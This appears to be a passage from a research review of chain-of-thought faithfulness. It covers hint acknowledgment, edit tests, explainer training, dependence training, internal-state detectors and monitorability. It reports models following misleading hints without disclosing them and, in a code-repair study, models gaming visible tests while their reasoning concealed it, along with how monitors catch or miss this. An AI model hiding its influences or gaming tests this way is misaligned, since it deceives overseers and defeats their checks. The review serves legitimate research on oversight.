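These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the visible answer. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, and 11.8% had them in neither place. By this count, models acknowledged appeals to a professor's authority more openly than any other kind of hint,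 but in *Lie to Me* these appeals had one of the lowest acknowledgment rates, at 53.9%. The results probably conflict because a model can mention the professor in its reasoning without indicating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high acknowledgment rate for one type of hint is therefore weak evidence about other types.

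If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove the written steps were irrelevant to its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports that Zaman and Srivastava, like Macar and colleagues, found that hints can influence answers through written reasoning that never mentions them.

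### Checking edit tests against human labels

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They cut Claude models' steps short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the steps varied substantially between tasks.

An average over many traces doesn't show which individual traces are faithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scored several edit tests on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that experts have labeled faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the share of traces for which each method's classification matched the experts' label.

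| Method | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 42.0% | 43.3% | 43.2% | 35.7% |
| Inserting mistakes | 57.5% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 46.4% |
| Removing steps | 51.7% | 36.7% | 72.4% | 39.3% |
| Cutting the trace short | 35.2% | 40.0% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 42.5% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 45.7% |
| A language model as judge | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |

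Even the algebra results are less impressive than they look. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 273 of the benchmark's 354 algebra traces are labelled faithful. A method that approved every trace would be right 77% of the time on that set, although the proportion of faithful traces may differ among those that Shen and colleagues used.

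The poor agreement may also reflect the experts' labels. An edit test measures whether the answer depends on the text, while the experts looked for signs such as an argument constructed to justify a predetermined answer. Disagreement between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean the edit test is wrong.

A newer design, used in the 2026 paper *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, combines editing a model's reasoning with asking the model to disclose what influenced its answer. The researchers inserted fragments into the reasoning. One fragment was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name, and another gave hatred of humans as the reason. They found that the inserted reasoning shaped the answers but that models would not disclose its influence. An answer can thus depend on the written reasoning even when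 the model's later explanation of that answer is unfaithful.

### Training a model on facts about its own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran interventions on a fixed model, the target, and recorded the results. They then trained a second model, the explainer, to state those results when prompted. In the main comparison, the explainer started as a copy of the target.

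One task uses activation patching. The target completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace one of its hidden states with the matching state from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to state whether the completion changes and, if so, to what. In another, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B", and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often explainers got both parts right when Qwen3-8B was the target.

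| Explainer | Patching results | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. After training, Qwen3-8B was better at explaining itself than Llama-3.1-8B was at explaining Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute the difference partly to privileged access, a model's ability to use its own hidden states to answer questions about itself.

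The training also generalized to some extent. In a third task, Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe which inputs activate particular directions in its hidden states. Its descriptions of whole hidden states, which had not appeared in training, predicted the actual activations with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for reusing the description of the most similar training example. With only 0.8% of the training features, the model reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance.

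This method changes only the report, because the target model's weights stay fixed. Training changes the explainer's weights, so it describes an earlier copy of itself. It also answers set questions about single-word predictions, so the results don't show that a model would report such facts unprompted while reasoning at length. Still, the reports it is trained to give depend on the target model's mechanism as well as its ordinary answers. The method would teach one of the two multiplying models to report that replacing the state for 48 changes its answer, and the other to report that it doesn't.

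### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behavior

Counterfactual training uses the model's answers to altered prompts instead of its hidden states. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer to the question without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

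When the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, stopping once the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. In one example, someone asks whether eating a husband's donut was wrong and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model mentioned this opinion only in passing and answered no. Afterward, it argued that the act was wrong, said it would adjust its response to the user's view, and still answered no. A step scorer could reasonably mark down the decision to defer to the user, but the text now discloses it.

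On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts score such results by taking the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers detected and the share of uninfluenced answers left unflagged. This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets.

The method mainly changes the model's stated reasoning. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the answers had barely changed. Hase and Potts didn't aim to stop models from following cues. They also didn't edit the new admissions of following cues to see whether the answer changed, so it remains unknown whether the answer depends on them.

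The gains carried over to new cues and new datasets, but not to every kind of influence. Training Qwen3-235B raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues that favor an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argue against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. In a separate experiment, where the altered prompts were related questions instead of the same question without a cue, training on the sentence task improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. Training on one type of altered prompt didn't help with the other.

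*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test of the model's stated reasoning. If the model calls a factor decisive in its reasoning trace, the researcher changes that factor in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. A trace could pass this test while omitting other influences on the answer.

### Making the answer depend on the steps

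Dependence training works from the other side by changing how the model gets from its text to its answer. An early example is FRODO, from Paul and colleagues' *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), which Hase and Potts list among the methods that aim to increase the causal importance of written reasoning. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step *r*ᵢ with a false or unrelated statement and scores the step by the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability:

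log p(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log p(*a* | *q*, *r*⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here *q* is the question, *a* the answer, *r* the original trace and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ the altered one. Fine-tuning then aims to make the answer depend more on the steps. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) makes small logical changes to the trace, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and penalizes the model if it keeps its original answer.

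Training of this kind includes edited strings that never appear in correct traces. After "12 × 34 = 58 + 360 =", for example, it favors 418 over the original answer, 408. But penalizing the original answer also penalizes a model that reaches it by correcting the false step. The training could therefore make a model depend more on the text but correct fewer errors.

*CASE* (2026) trains a model on edited reasoning paired with misleading and empty instructions, so that it learns to answer from the reasoning instead of the instruction. It also restricts the path from instruction to answer when the model is in use. Across three models and four benchmarks, its faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best competing method. The improvement transferred between datasets better than other methods' did, and accuracy stayed competitive. Because the method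 includes the restriction during use, the 37% doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

Jia and colleagues kept the rewards of reinforcement learning the same but changed the way training updates the weights. One variant blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during the update. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes. They compared these variants with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks.

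In the first, a small model did arithmetic with a hint from a "Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hint without reliably mentioning it. The modified methods produced more mentions, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. Counting mentions is a crude measure because any trace that contains the hint's value counts. When the hint is right, a correct calculation contains that value anyway. As a stronger test, the researchers changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. With ordinary training, changes in the prompt increasingly affected the answer more than changes in the trace did. With CoT Gradient and the two attention-based variants, changes in the trace had about as much effect as changes in the prompt, or more.

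The second task was to repair faulty code, with rewards for passing visible tests. All the methods led models to write tables of the expected outputs, which passed nearly all visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described routine debugging and almost never contained the table. Models trained with CoT Gradient and two of the other variants still cheated, but the table appeared in their reasoning much more often, so a monitor reading the trace could find the cheating.

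The third task tested generalization. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. Models trained with CoT Gradient and models trained the ordinary way followed these hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model disclosed the hints in its traces less and less, but with CoT Gradient, disclosure remained high.

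These results suggest that the method changes both the reasoning trace and the model's computation, although shortcuts often remain. They don't show that the trace's text contains all the information the model uses to answer. Even if an answer token cannot attend to the prompt, it can attend to hidden states at the trace's positions. Those states were computed with access to the prompt, so they may carry a hint that the text omits. The method may therefore move a computation to the trace's positions without getting the model to write it down.

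### Comparing written reasoning with circuits and hidden states

Several 2026 methods look for unfaithful traces by examining a model's internal activity. Shen and colleagues select informative words in each sentence of a trace, then use circuit tracing, the technique behind the addition study in an earlier section, to estimate which internal features influenced those words. They build one graph of the reasoning from these estimates and a second from the average hidden states of the displayed sentences. A detector trained on labeled examples classifies the trace as unfaithful if the two graphs differ too much.

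The detector agreed with the experts on 69% of traces in logic, 78% in misconceptions, 77% in algebra and 78% in biomedicine. It beat the edit tests and the judge on all four sets, but its algebra score only equals the 77% that approving every trace would achieve on the full benchmark. Detectors also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects in most cases.

Wang and colleagues read hidden states with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a state at one layer will affect the words the model produces later. Their detector tracks these readings across layers and through the trace. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful traces, so a detector that labels every trace faithful scores 50%. Their detector averaged about 75% with Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama-3.1-8B across five datasets. Individual results ranged from 62%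 in biomedicine to 88% on a set of hint tests.

The labels in that set record whether a trace that followed a hint acknowledged it. They describe the text, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the language of acknowledgment. Most of the traces also came from other models. The researchers fed them through Qwen or Llama and read the resulting hidden states, which reflect how those models process the text, not how the original model produced it. The results show that hidden states help predict the labels, but they don't establish that the detector has found a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its own computation.

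*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the intermediate answer in a model's explanation also appears in its earlier hidden states. For example, a question about the home country of the director of *Persona* requires an intermediate answer, Ingmar Bergman. The model answers the question first and explains afterward. The researchers extract the person named in the explanation and use the same model to translate its earlier hidden states into words. They count the explanation as faithful if the name appears in any of the states where they expect it.

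Among correct answers, this share ranged from 48% for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 69% for the largest. The smallest model's explanations were faithful more often when its answers were wrong (58%), which illustrates that an explanation can accurately report a bad process. But the test assumes that the translation finds every relevant name. It also treats the presence of a name as evidence that the model used it, although the first section showed that a name can be present without being used.

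To study what written steps do inside a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Dura and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from runs with written steps into runs without them. Replacing one head's output at a time had little effect, but replacing those of a selected group moved the answer's probabilities toward those of the run with steps. Random activations didn't produce this shift. Activations from other questions produced a smaller one, which suggests that part of the effect comes from a general way of producing answers rather than the content of a particular solution. The method provides causal evidence about written reasoning, but it doesn't determine whether a given trace is faithful.

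### Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor

A monitor might be unable to use a trace even if training made it faithful. A November 2026 position paper by Li and colleagues, whose security traces appeared in the first section, argues that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. It defines monitorability by whether a particular monitor can detect a particular behavior better than a simple baseline.

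Their security study is meant to show a case where a monitor fails despite causal evidence of the kind faithfulness requires. They found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's hidden states that indicated whether a trace identified a vulnerability, then replaced each state's component along it with an average value. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Yet the jury of language models matched the human labels on only 42% of the analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. A second expert with the same information agreed with the first much more closely than the jury did.

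This is a good demonstration of monitor failure but weak evidence of faithfulness. The difference in verdicts was only borderline significant (p = 0.051), and Li and colleagues don't treat it as full validation of the traces. The modular systems in the previous section are a cleaner case. Their logs accurately record which steps they carried out, but an overseer may not know enough about airplane design to tell whether a step was sensible.

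Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B questions in which an authority endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 selected cases as influenced or not. The reasoning traces weren't needed for this, because a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right. Seven patching experiments did not find a compact mechanism behind the influence. This doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful, since the mechanism may be spread across the network and 73% of the traces mentioned the authority.

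The code-repair experiment by Jia and colleagues separates the properties more clearly. After ordinary training, a simple pattern check on the code found the cheating even though the reasoning concealed it. Together with the modular example, this result supports the position paper's main claim better than the paper's own two studies do.

The paper proposes that researchers list every link an oversight claim depends on (from model to trace, from trace to answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict) and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the authority study, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag influenced answers on similar cases, but not showing students the traces as accounts of how the model reached its answers.

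Li and colleagues accept the objection that imperfect reasoning traces can still be useful, but want claims of usefulness to name the monitor, the baseline and the cases tested. Another objection is that stronger monitors will solve the problem. A better monitor could have caught the false claim about null characters, but catching it wouldn't show that the trace reflected the model's computation. Also, once monitors surpass human experts, agreement with human labels will no longer be enough to validate them. In computer security, researchers could instead run the reported exploit to see whether it works.
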